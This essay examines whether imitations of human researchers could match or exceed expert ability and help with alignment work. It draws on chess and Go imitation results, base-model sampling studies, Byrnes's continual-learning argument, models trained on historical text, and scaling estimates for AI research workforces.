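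We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that an imperfect imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what the person would do, and that we shouldn't want that guarantee. An imitation of a great mathematician could have the same problem. If it couldn't find her proofs, its closest imitation of her might be to write convincing accounts of her failed attempts.

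The example works because the measure treats fast and slow stacking as entirely different actions. If the record showed only whether the tower stood, the robot could match the person perfectly by stacking slowly 95% of the time. But someone would have to decide in advance that speed doesn't matter, which is easy for blocks but hard for research. Another remedy is for the person to operate the robot by remote control, so that its arm can repeat every demonstration. An expert might similarly write out her reasoning in steps small enough for a network to follow, but this would help only with steps she could put into words.

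Christiano's own answer is to fall back on maximisation, for example by having someone rate how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour and training the robot to get high ratings. He calls this sensible, but it brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### How an imitation can beat the people it copied

An imitation can outperform its sources if their mistakes cancel out. When 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

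Developers can get the effect of this kind of vote without counting by lowering a network's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of 1, the network follows the probabilities it learned. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable action, which for a network imitating a mixture of people is the one with the most support among them. A low temperature can also improve on a single person. If the bookkeeper checks odd payment requests 90% of the time, a low-temperature imitation would almost always check them.

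Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training networks on the moves of online chess games, written as text without the players' ratings. Each network learned only from players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of only 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they tend to blunder in different ways.

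The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest this is because these players' games were less varied, and they did find less variety in the positions they could compare. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

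Voting also discards rare knowledge. Suppose 1,000 people have written about why some safety method fails. One knows the real reason, and 600 share the same mistaken explanation. A network that samples at a temperature of 1 gives the right explanation about once in a thousand attempts, so 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of including it. At a temperature near zero, the network always gives the popular mistake. The right explanation can be recovered only if the network's answers stay varied and someone can recognise the right one among hundreds of wrong ones.

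The vote can give the right answer with much less knowledge if the experts make different mistakes. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about them. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a network trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Voting works less well with real people, because they often pick up the same misconceptions from one another.

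A network can still do well despite shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% over both fields. If the lawyer writes nine tenths of the text on law, and the doctor nine tenths of the text on medicine, a network that samples from the mixture is right 84% of the time in both fields, which beats either person's average without any voting. This is consistent with the proof about mixtures, which covers the case where everyone contributes equally in every situation.

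In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, networks became almost perfectly accurate this way even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. So an imitation could have the best available knowledge in every field at once, which no person has. That would help a great deal with alignment work that draws on several fields, but not where non-experts write more than the people who understand the problem.

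The researchers also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first fact needed and another knew the second. A network that had to answer immediately was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. Writing out the intermediate step raised accuracy to more than 60%. Combining people's knowledge can therefore produce answers that are new to everyone. But each answer followed directly from two known facts, and the researchers say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

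### Chess and Go with and without search

Games offer the clearest measurements of how close imitation comes to expert skill. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) reviews the evidence from chess and Go. The weakest Maia networks, which imitate human chess players, seemed to play better than the people they copied, at least at low temperatures. But networks trained on stronger players improved much less than the players did. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than they were, except in very fast games, where people must rely on intuition. In Go, networks trained on masters' games reached only the middle of the expert range.

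One likely reason is that strong players look ahead, while a network that picks a move at once may not. Jacob and colleagues therefore added a search to the Maia networks and to a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional Go games. For each move, the program tried 50 continuations, concentrating on those the network rated as likely or promising, and compared them using the network's estimate of who was winning. The method balances the expected result against a penalty for departing from the imitation's probabilities. Developers strike a similar balance when they train assistants with reinforcement learning.

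With some settings, the programs won over 90% of their games against the same network without search and also predicted human moves slightly better. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100, which fits the idea that better players plan more and that a little search recovers some of this planning. When the researchers weakened the penalty too far, the programs played less like the stronger players, and accuracy for that group fell to 52.4%, below the 53.2% achieved without search.

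Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then measured strength directly, in 7,483 games between people and several versions of Maia and ALLIE. One version of ALLIE adjusted its amount of search according to how long the network predicted a person would think about the move. The table shows how strongly each version of ALLIE played against opponents of two levels.

| Version of ALLIE | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
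|---|---|---|
| Imitation without search | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most probable move, with the label set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| The same amount of search for every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

With imitation alone, the chess model ALLIE matched weaker players almost exactly but fell 364 rating points short of the strongest, a gap at which it would lose about eight or nine of every ten game points. Asking it to play as a 2500-rated player and taking its most probable move closed only a third of the gap. When it also searched ahead, for longer on moves where humans think longer, it matched the strength of its opponents, although it had learned only from human games.

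A program can predict chess players' moves well and still play much worse than they do, because a few bad moves decide many games. If a program plays 99% of its moves as well as an expert and blunders on the rest, it has a 33% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. People who played ALLIE often complained about its blunders late in the game. Rare mistakes may do similar damage in alignment research, since one wrong step can invalidate a long argument.

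Better networks might reduce the need for search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves without search. ALLIE predicted 55.9% with search, using a network more than four times as large. Maia-3 improved on earlier programs most when predicting the moves of highly rated players, which suggests that part of the earlier shortfall came from network design. But Maia-3 could predict more moves correctly and still make the rare blunders that cost games.

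The same paper also gives evidence that a network can learn to play well without search if it has better training data. The researchers trained a network of the same design on games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself, using search. The new network did no search of its own, yet it earned a higher tournament rating than every searchless program of a different design. Its training data recorded how Leela had distributed its search among the possible moves, while a human game records only the move the player chose. So imitation of humans may be weak at expert level less because of imitation itself than because human records contain so little information.

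It is uncertain whether research could benefit as chess did. A chess program can work out the exact position that follows each move, and can learn from millions of finished games who is likely to win. A researcher can't calculate the result of pursuing an idea in this way, and may not learn for years whether the idea was any good. An imitation of Alice could think for longer by writing out possible approaches and criticising them, as she might, but it would have to rely on its imitation of her judgement at every step.

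### What base models can do with many attempts

Developers can make a related comparison between a base language model, which comes close to pure imitation, and the same model after outcome-based reinforcement learning. They usually use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with a large k measures what it can do at all.

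Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how base models and versions trained with reinforcement learning performed on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a large base model given 128 attempts solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version.

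A simplified case shows how this can happen. A base model answers each of 100 hard problems correctly in 2% of its attempts, so it solves about 2 of them with one attempt each and about 92 with 128 attempts each. Training then raises the success rate to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model solves about 30 with one attempt each, but it can't solve more than 50 however many attempts it gets.

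The researchers read one base model's answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it could solve, and for 24 out of 25 they found at least one attempt with sound reasoning, so the base models were not just making lucky guesses. They also found that the base models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing abilities more reliable, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

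That finding supports the view that an imitator can have much more ability than it usually shows. But someone would still have to recognise the one good answer out of 128, which is much harder in alignment research than in programming.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, get better answers from a base model without further training or any way to check the answers. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions to which the model assigns a higher overall probability. In effect, it raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power, which makes likely answers far more likely.

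Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities at each step separately. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a problem start with algebra and all continue the same way, while 60% start with a diagram and split equally among three continuations. A low temperature favours the diagram because it is the more common start. Karan and Du's method favours algebra because the single algebraic solution has a probability of 40%, while each diagram solution has only 20%. The method can therefore avoid a common start that leads to no clearly good continuation.

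On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the method raised one base model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the same model's score to 78.5%. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the method scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning scored 53.7%. The method had to generate almost nine times as much text as usual, which is a small drawback if the alternative is a system that nobody can trust.

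Raising the model's probabilities to a power has the same weakness as voting. In the safety method example, the popular mistake is 600 times as probable as the right explanation. If each explanation is a single possible answer, taking the fourth power increases this ratio to about 130 billion to 1. Raising probabilities to a power works when the model's most confident answers tend to be right, which is common in school and competition mathematics but may be rare in a field where most people are confused.

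More recent results don't change the general picture, but they weaken the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two recent base models can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though they rarely succeed on a given attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if developers order the problems well. A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, because no attempt earns a reward, so it helps to start with problems the model can sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues studied fairly small public models, and the systems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026 may have learned much more from their rewards.

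Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, clearly widened the range of problems the weaker model could solve. As with the chess network that learned from Leela, imitation worked well when the teacher was strong and the record was detailed. But both teachers owed much of their skill to reinforcement learning. To get the same benefit from imitating people, developers would need the best human experts to record very large amounts of their reasoning in similar detail.

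### Copying one particular expert

A team could avoid the problems of mixtures by having the system learn general knowledge from everyone else and then imitate Alice alone. Researchers have improved their predictions of individual chess players by training further on those players' games, as Monroe and colleagues recount. Outside games, attempts to copy particular people have had mixed results.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners and had to say which was the author. When the partners were the system and another friend pretending to be the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the partners were the system and the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds,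 neither result differs reliably from chance. The conversations were about imaginary emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a roof, so the results show at most that the system sounded like the author.

Copying how someone decides seems to be harder. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of digital twins based on more than 500 survey answers from each person. The twins' responses had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, so they accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. They were only modestly better than a language model that knew nothing about the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also notes that a system can match a population's averages without matching the variation between people. Survey answers are a poor basis for copying a researcher, and years of notes, drafts and discussions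 might work much better. But these results give no reason to think a small sample of Alice's behaviour would be enough.

*Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes two things that a copy of a professional should have: competence (how good its work is) and fidelity to the person (whose judgement it reflects). It recommends testing the copy on decisions the person made that developers kept out of the training data, and comparing it with an ordinary assistant that knows the person's preferences. For Alice, the most important decisions would be the few where she saw something her colleagues had missed. There might be only a dozen of these in her whole career, which is too few to teach a network much and barely enough to test one.

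## Whether an imitation can keep learning as a person does

An imitation of Alice copies her as she was when the records ended, but the real Alice goes on learning. In a year she may think with concepts she doesn't have today, perhaps including some that nobody has today. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for gaining lasting new concepts and skills while working. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that no system can acquire this ability by imitation.

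Byrnes meant this as a narrow point, and did not claim that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence. He was partly answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had suggested that models might only need to read much longer texts at once. Byrnes thinks that would help a model keep track of information but would not give it new understanding, just as no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years of learning in between.

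### Why a frozen network might stop improving

Byrnes starts with the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It has one rule for choosing its next move and another for changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, based on the move's result. It begins with random weights and improves as it runs, with no expert to copy. He thinks human brains learn in a broadly similar way.

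Suppose developers train an imitator to predict this program's moves over its first million steps of practice, and then freeze the imitator's weights. The imitator may well play as the program did at any stage covered by the training data. But Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next 10 million moves to the point of using strategies absent from that data. The program improved by changing its weights millions of times, and each change built on earlier ones. The imitator would have to reproduce the result using only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes as it handles an input. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where so much learning leads is to do the learning, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

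With unlimited computing power, an imitator could consider every possible program, including the one that learns Breakout, and would eventually settle on it. Real imitators are mostly transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Training can only find the transformer whose behaviour comes closest to the learner's, and the closest one may not learn at all.

Byrnes had earlier put a version of this to Cole Wyeth using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Developers would stop AlphaZero's training at a rating of 2500 and show an imitator every stage of its progress up to then. The imitator, with its weights frozen, would have to continue that progress to 3500, where it should score about 99.7% against its 2500-rated self. Wyeth first agreed that this could not work, but then said that future imitators could do it if they could also practise for about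 as many games as AlphaZero would need.

Byrnes compares the climb from 2500 to 3500 to what a person does in going from confusion to expertise in a new field. He thinks language models can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because plenty of people have written about that branch. He doesn't think they can imitate the process of spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet. He allows that they might match a group of human geniuses for a minute. People don't learn much in a minute, and there is evidence that a transformer can reproduce a few steps of learning in its activations.

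### The linear algebra case

Byrnes's clearest example is a language model trained without any linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. Its training text would either predate the subject or be modern text with everything that depends on the subject removed. Developers would give the model a scratchpad and put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, which is the text it can use while it works. The model would then have to answer hard questions that the textbooks don't cover and add something to the subject. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not.

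The concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without knowing what matrices do. To a newcomer, most sentences in the book connect one meaningless term to another. A student's brain changes as she studies, so a page that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. The model's weights don't change, so it still reads every page as a newcomer would.

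A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass. The pass goes through a fixed number of layers, each working on the results of the layers below it. When the model moves on to the next token, its early layers can't use what its late layers computed for the previous one. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps of thought can build on one another before the model produces a token. Byrnes thinks that understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more steps than that.

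He adds that giving the model the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices wouldn't help, since the model would have to understand the notes too. If he is right, the fuller records of human thought that Christiano suggested collecting would help an imitation do what the person could already do, but would not teach it to keep learning.

### Whether notes can take the place of learning

One critic replied that the scratchpad removes the limit on steps. When a model writes a token, the output of its last layer becomes an input to its first layer in the next pass. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore take up to a million sequential steps. Byrnes answered that the scratchpad notes only make the textbook longer, and that each pass still has to make sense of all of it from the beginning.

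The disagreement is ultimately about how many layers a network needs to recover an idea from its own notes. Suppose each concept in a subject builds on the one before, and a 100-layer network needs five layers to recover each concept. After 20 concepts, it would need all its layers to recover what it had already learned, and would have none left for learning more. But if good notes let it recover the latest concept in 20 layers, however many earlier concepts that one builds on, it would always have 80 layers for new work. Byrnes expects something like the first case, and his critic thinks the second is possible.

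Notes also carry little information per token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next. The critic thought models might manage despite this limit, because ordinary training already somewhat rewards a network for quickly absorbing a newly explained concept, which helps it predict the rest of the document.

He conceded that current models are bad at it and that predicting text might never make them good at it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might teach them the skill by rewarding them for writing explanations that suit them, trying several, and noticing when one hasn't worked. That is a reasonable hope for language models in general, but it gives little reason to expect the skill from pure imitation, since the skill would come from rewards for results.

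Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes and thought the limit came from the transformer rather than from imitation. A transformer can carry out only about as many successive learning steps in a pass as it has layers, whether developers trained it by imitation or by reward. A network that carried a large internal state from one word to the next might escape this limit. Byrnes doubts that anyone could train such a network in practice, but he does hold the broader view that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to learn for years. If so, today's strongest AI systems have the same weakness, and imitations would fall behind only when somebody built a system that really updates itself, which Byrnes expects to happen.

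One line of research tries to show that a frozen network can learn by imitation. Networks are trained on the whole training history of a reinforcement learner, with the aim that they will then improve in the same way. Byrnes considers these papers misleading. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, and you then beat it in two, you have learned how to beat that boss, but that doesn't mean you have learned how to learn. He wanted to see a network surpass the best play the reinforcement learner had shown it. A commenter offered one paper as an example, then agreed that he had misread its graph, but still thought the network's success on unfamiliar tasks might count.

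Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a standard rule for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning correctly up to step 100. This shows that a network can imitate a learning rule for longer than the runs it was trained on. But the slot-machine rule only requires tracking how often each machine has paid out, which is very different from building one concept on another.

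It is also possible that useful research needs few new concepts. Byrnes's critic observed that a lot of AI research remains to be done using the well-developed ideas of statistics and machine learning. The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* likewise cautions that even if people learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, the model may still have new insights in it. Much safety work, including security reviews and tests of known methods, probably needs few new concepts. But if Soares is right that alignment takes qualitatively new ways of thinking, an imitation would be weakest at the work the plan most needs it to do.

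A commenter worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out AI doing programming tasks that take an expert eight hours, since a person learns a little during such a task. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do these tasks without learning anything, by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary work, because he can attribute any success to recombination. The linear algebra experiment is valuable because he couldn't explain success in it that way.

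### What models trained on old text can learn

Byrnes said that nobody had run that experiment. In April 2026, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) described something close to it. The researchers trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931, so it had read nothing about digital computers. They showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem.

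Talkie solved some of the problems, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers took this as a sign that it had some grasp of inverse functions. Models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code, did far better. The historical models improved slowly but steadily as they got bigger.

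This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it is a weak test of his argument, because a few examples are much less material than a textbook and talkie is not very capable at anything. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several historical models with modern ones, including on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

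| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The modern model in the table is less than a third of talkie's size and performs far better. Old text is scarce, and scanning introduces many errors. Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens for their model, TypewriterLM. Part of the gap arises because some questions require knowledge from after the period covered by the historical models' training text. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their tests, talkie's shortfall against a modern twin roughly halved.

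So it means little that these models have not made the great discoveries of the twentieth century. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on everything written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes some first attempts at such tests. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it puzzling observations that physicists of the time could have made. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it didn't develop the idea, and mostly it imitated the style of old physics writing.

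A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into collections of old text through misdated documents and modern annotations. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he signed after its training text was supposed to end.

The problem is much worse with ordinary models, which are trained on the history of science. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion weights could tell which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence in a new way, using three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time when the names were disguised, which is no better than guessing. The one exception was Einstein against Lorentz, where it was right every time even with disguised names,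 perhaps because the story was still recognisable. The test covered only one fairly small model and five episodes, but it shows how easily memory can be mistaken for scientific judgement.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind goes further than Byrnes in one respect. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that a language model could probably work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them, because so little data suggested them. He thinks a model would need something like a simulated physical world to form such assumptions. He bases this argument on the history of one theory and reports no experiment that tests it. The argument is also about inventing concepts, while the linear algebra case is only about whether a model can learn them from a book.

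Better tests should be possible soon. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Researchers could give one copy of such a model a set of textbooks to read and train another copy on the same books. If the trained copy could go beyond the books and the reading copy couldn't, that would strongly support Byrnes. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a 2026 talk that they measure how capable AI agents already are, not how much they learn.

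### Byrnes's evidence and the results since March 2026

Byrnes supported his prediction with observations about the language models of the time. Developers were spending billions of dollars a year on training data, which he thought they would hardly need to do if models could learn new concepts as they worked. People doing very original work reported that models got confused and fell back on familiar ideas. Models did worst on unusual private software with many interconnected parts. Mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not yet produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

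Later evidence counts most against the remark about mathematicians. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the May 2026 result on the unit distance problem a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. Mullainathan added that the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature. At least one of the mathematical results that followed seemed to James Maynard to contain a real new idea.

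These results make it harder to believe that models can only rearrange what people have written, but they don't refute the argument about stacked concepts. A few small abstractions inside one proof add only a few layers of new concepts, and a model that has read nearly all of mathematics starts with most of the concepts it needs. Reinforcement learning also shaped the systems that produced these results, so an imitation might not be able to achieve them.

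A July 2026 experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues fits Byrnes's view better. They gave an AI model data from many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned a different, wrong law for each system instead of the one law they shared. This was a specialised model, whereas a language model has read about Newton. But the result suggests that learning to predict doesn't automatically give a system the concept that would make prediction simple.

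### Imitating the way a person learns

Wyeth, whose plan depends on imitations that last, agrees that reading without any change to the weights probably won't be enough. He has long argued this, but says thinking this way has made his forecasts worse. He now leans towards betting that fairly small additions would be enough, such as occasionally training a model further on its own reasoning.

One such method is context distillation. A model first works with its notes in view, and developers then train it to give the same answers without them. This puts the content of the notes into the weights, so the model can start on eigenvectors without having to work out matrices again. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that writing, retrieving and distilling notes might together be enough, but allows that something more basic may be missing. It says with more confidence that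 large models already trained on a great deal of text are much less prone to an older problem, in which new training wipes out what a network learned before. Byrnes accepts that a system like this would be learning in his sense, but doubts that language models left to themselves could use it to acquire useful new concepts.

He also thinks that adding any such process undermines the reason for using imitations, which is Wyeth's argument that pure imitation is probably safe. Byrnes's example is a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If developers then let it keep improving by rewarding its score, it will soon stop being kind. On this view, Wyeth's argument covers only a frozen imitation, which can't keep learning. Commercial practice gives this worry some support. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its model as often as every five hours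 using reinforcement learning on how customers use it.

Wyeth replied that he had a different system in mind, one that learns because people learn, and in the way they do. Training would still score it only on how well it predicts a person, but over a long enough period that it has to predict how the person changes. While running, it might actually change its own weights, using an update rule it had learned by imitation. Wyeth conceded that developers would first need a good continual learning method, which imitation would then shape to match a person.

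Byrnes restated the idea as a search through a large family of learning programs for the one that matches Joe. He agreed that this could work in principle, then asked about the million copies.

They then disagree about whether anyone can build such a thing. Byrnes points out that even ambitious searches for new learning programs choose among options that take only about 100 bits to describe, far less than the code of a real learning program. Nobody has written down a family of programs known to include human learning, though starting closer to the right answer would make the search smaller. The search would also need long records of people mastering difficult subjects, and such records are rare. Cohen's households could in principle supply them if the recording continued for years.

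It is also hard to tell whether the imitation has learned as Joe would have. Suppose it updates itself every night, and each update leaves 99.9% of its choices as Joe would have made them. If the errors never cancel, only about 69% of its choices still match his after a year, and at 100 times human speed that year takes less than four days. But Joe would have changed over a year too, so a faithful imitation should show some of this difference. We can't check how much, because the real Joe has lived through only four days and there is no Joe with a year's more learning to compare the imitation with.

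The version of Cohen's plan in which real people step in avoids this problem, because the system keeps learning from them. Its weights change only to match what a person actually did, so the case for its safety still applies. But new concepts have to come from people first. If solving alignment took ten new concepts in a row, and the best researchers needed six months for each, the work would take five years, and simply running more imitations wouldn't change that. The imitations could shorten it by testing every idea as soon as someone had it, and by doing the routine work that keeps researchers from thinking.

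## How much copies and speed add to human-level ability

With extra computing power, an imitation of Alice can achieve more by running as more copies, thinking faster in each copy, and having the copies work together more closely than people do. Byrnes's example of a million Joes multiplied the number of copies by their speed. That is reasonable for a security review, because each copy can check a different program. But in research, the copies may have to wait for experiments or for one another, so the same workforce could achieve far less.

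### Faster thinking

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If w is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ( w + (1 − w) ÷ s )

Suppose Alice spends 20% of her time waiting for experiments that she can't speed up. A copy of her that thinks 100 times faster would finish the same project 4.8 times as fast, and even faster thinking could never make it more than 5 times as fast. If experiments take half her time, the copy is only about twice as fast as she is. If she is a theorist who spends 1% of her time waiting for experiments, the copy is about 50 times as fast.

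These limits assume the copy works the way Alice does. With so much time to think between experiments, it could choose them better. If thinking ten times as much per project meant it needed only a quarter of the experiments, it would finish 7.7 times sooner. It could also start other projects while it waited, though this would not speed up the first.

More chips will not always make a training run finish sooner, because some of its calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a laboratory carry out more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, discusses this limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

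AI developers have not yet seen a large overall speed-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Amdahl's law would predict this if half the work had not become any faster, because the overall pace could then not double. But Anthropic also judged the model far from able to replace its researchers, so this result is weak evidence of what faithful copies of those researchers would achieve.

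It is also unclear how fast copies could think. The same month, a team of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, and work on the problem took 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. If 10,000 agents wrote all of it at a steady rate, each produced about 40 tokens a second, roughly 12 times as fast as a person speaks. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the run. Even so, it would be closer to ten times human speed than to the 10,000 times in Arbital's example.

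### More copies

Economists often assume that research output grows as the number of researchers, N, raised to a power λ (lambda):

output = N^λ

If research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, then doubling the researchers doubles the output when λ is 1. Doubling the output takes four times as many researchers when λ is 0.5, and 32 times as many when λ is 0.2. A million copies of one researcher would therefore produce 1,000 times her output at λ = 0.5, but only about 16 times at λ = 0.2. Some of the copies' effort would go into repeating one another's work, explaining results and waiting for shared equipment.

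The value of λ depends on the task. It should be close to 1 for the security review and close to 0 for a proof in which each step builds on the previous one. Alignment research includes both kinds of work.

Estimates of how many copies could run are very large. Chan and colleagues estimated in 2026 that one developer's existing computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 vision of hundreds of millions of AI agents doing a decade of research in a year.

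Such companies now employ thousands of people, so adding millions of copies would increase their workforce about a thousandfold. That would make research 32 times as productive if λ is 0.5, but only 4 times if λ is 0.2. If imitations cost 100 times as much to run as current systems, the workforce would grow only tenfold, and research would be 3.2 or 1.6 times as productive. Aschenbrenner's vision fits a low λ. For example, if a field of 10,000 researchers (an invented figure) grew to 100 million and progress became ten times faster, λ would be 0.25.

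An experiment with trained teams gives another rough estimate of λ. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a small organization, in which a chief executive could hire up to eight specialists. The organizations scored about as well as a single agent that wrote as much text in total, and their estimated time was about a third as long. If all nine agents were working, a threefold speed-up means that λ was about 0.5. But the benchmark tasks lasted hours at most, and nine agents is far fewer than a million.

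Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can describe such large numbers of researchers. The formula implies that enough researchers could make progress at any speed. His counterexample is trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that a field can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that this limit depends on its tools for dividing up work and combining the results. If the limit were 10,000 and λ were 0.5, a million copies would produce 100 times one researcher's output rather than 1,000 times.

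Better tools would raise the limit. Trammell expects a large jump when AI takes over research, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share their code and records. But raising the limit further is a research problem, and he says economists have barely studied how fast it could rise.

Experiments also need chips, which can limit how much a growing workforce gets done. Suppose a laboratory splits its chips evenly between running copies and running experiments, then finds a way to run each copy on a tenth as many chips. It can run ten times as many copies, but each will have only a tenth as many chips for its experiments. This matters less if the equipment grows with the workforce. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents taught robots new skills by trial and error, each using its own robot and borrowing successful methods from the others. Adding more agent-robot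 pairs greatly reduced the time they needed to find a working method.

An owner with limited computing power may have to choose between more copies and faster ones. Suppose that running one copy 100 times faster takes as much computing power as running 100 copies at normal speed. The table compares two ways of using that computing power. An output of 1 is what one researcher produces at human speed.

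| Workforce | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A million copies at human speed | 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed, with no waiting | 10,000 | 631 |
| 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed, waiting for experiments as in Alice's 20% case | 481 | 30 |

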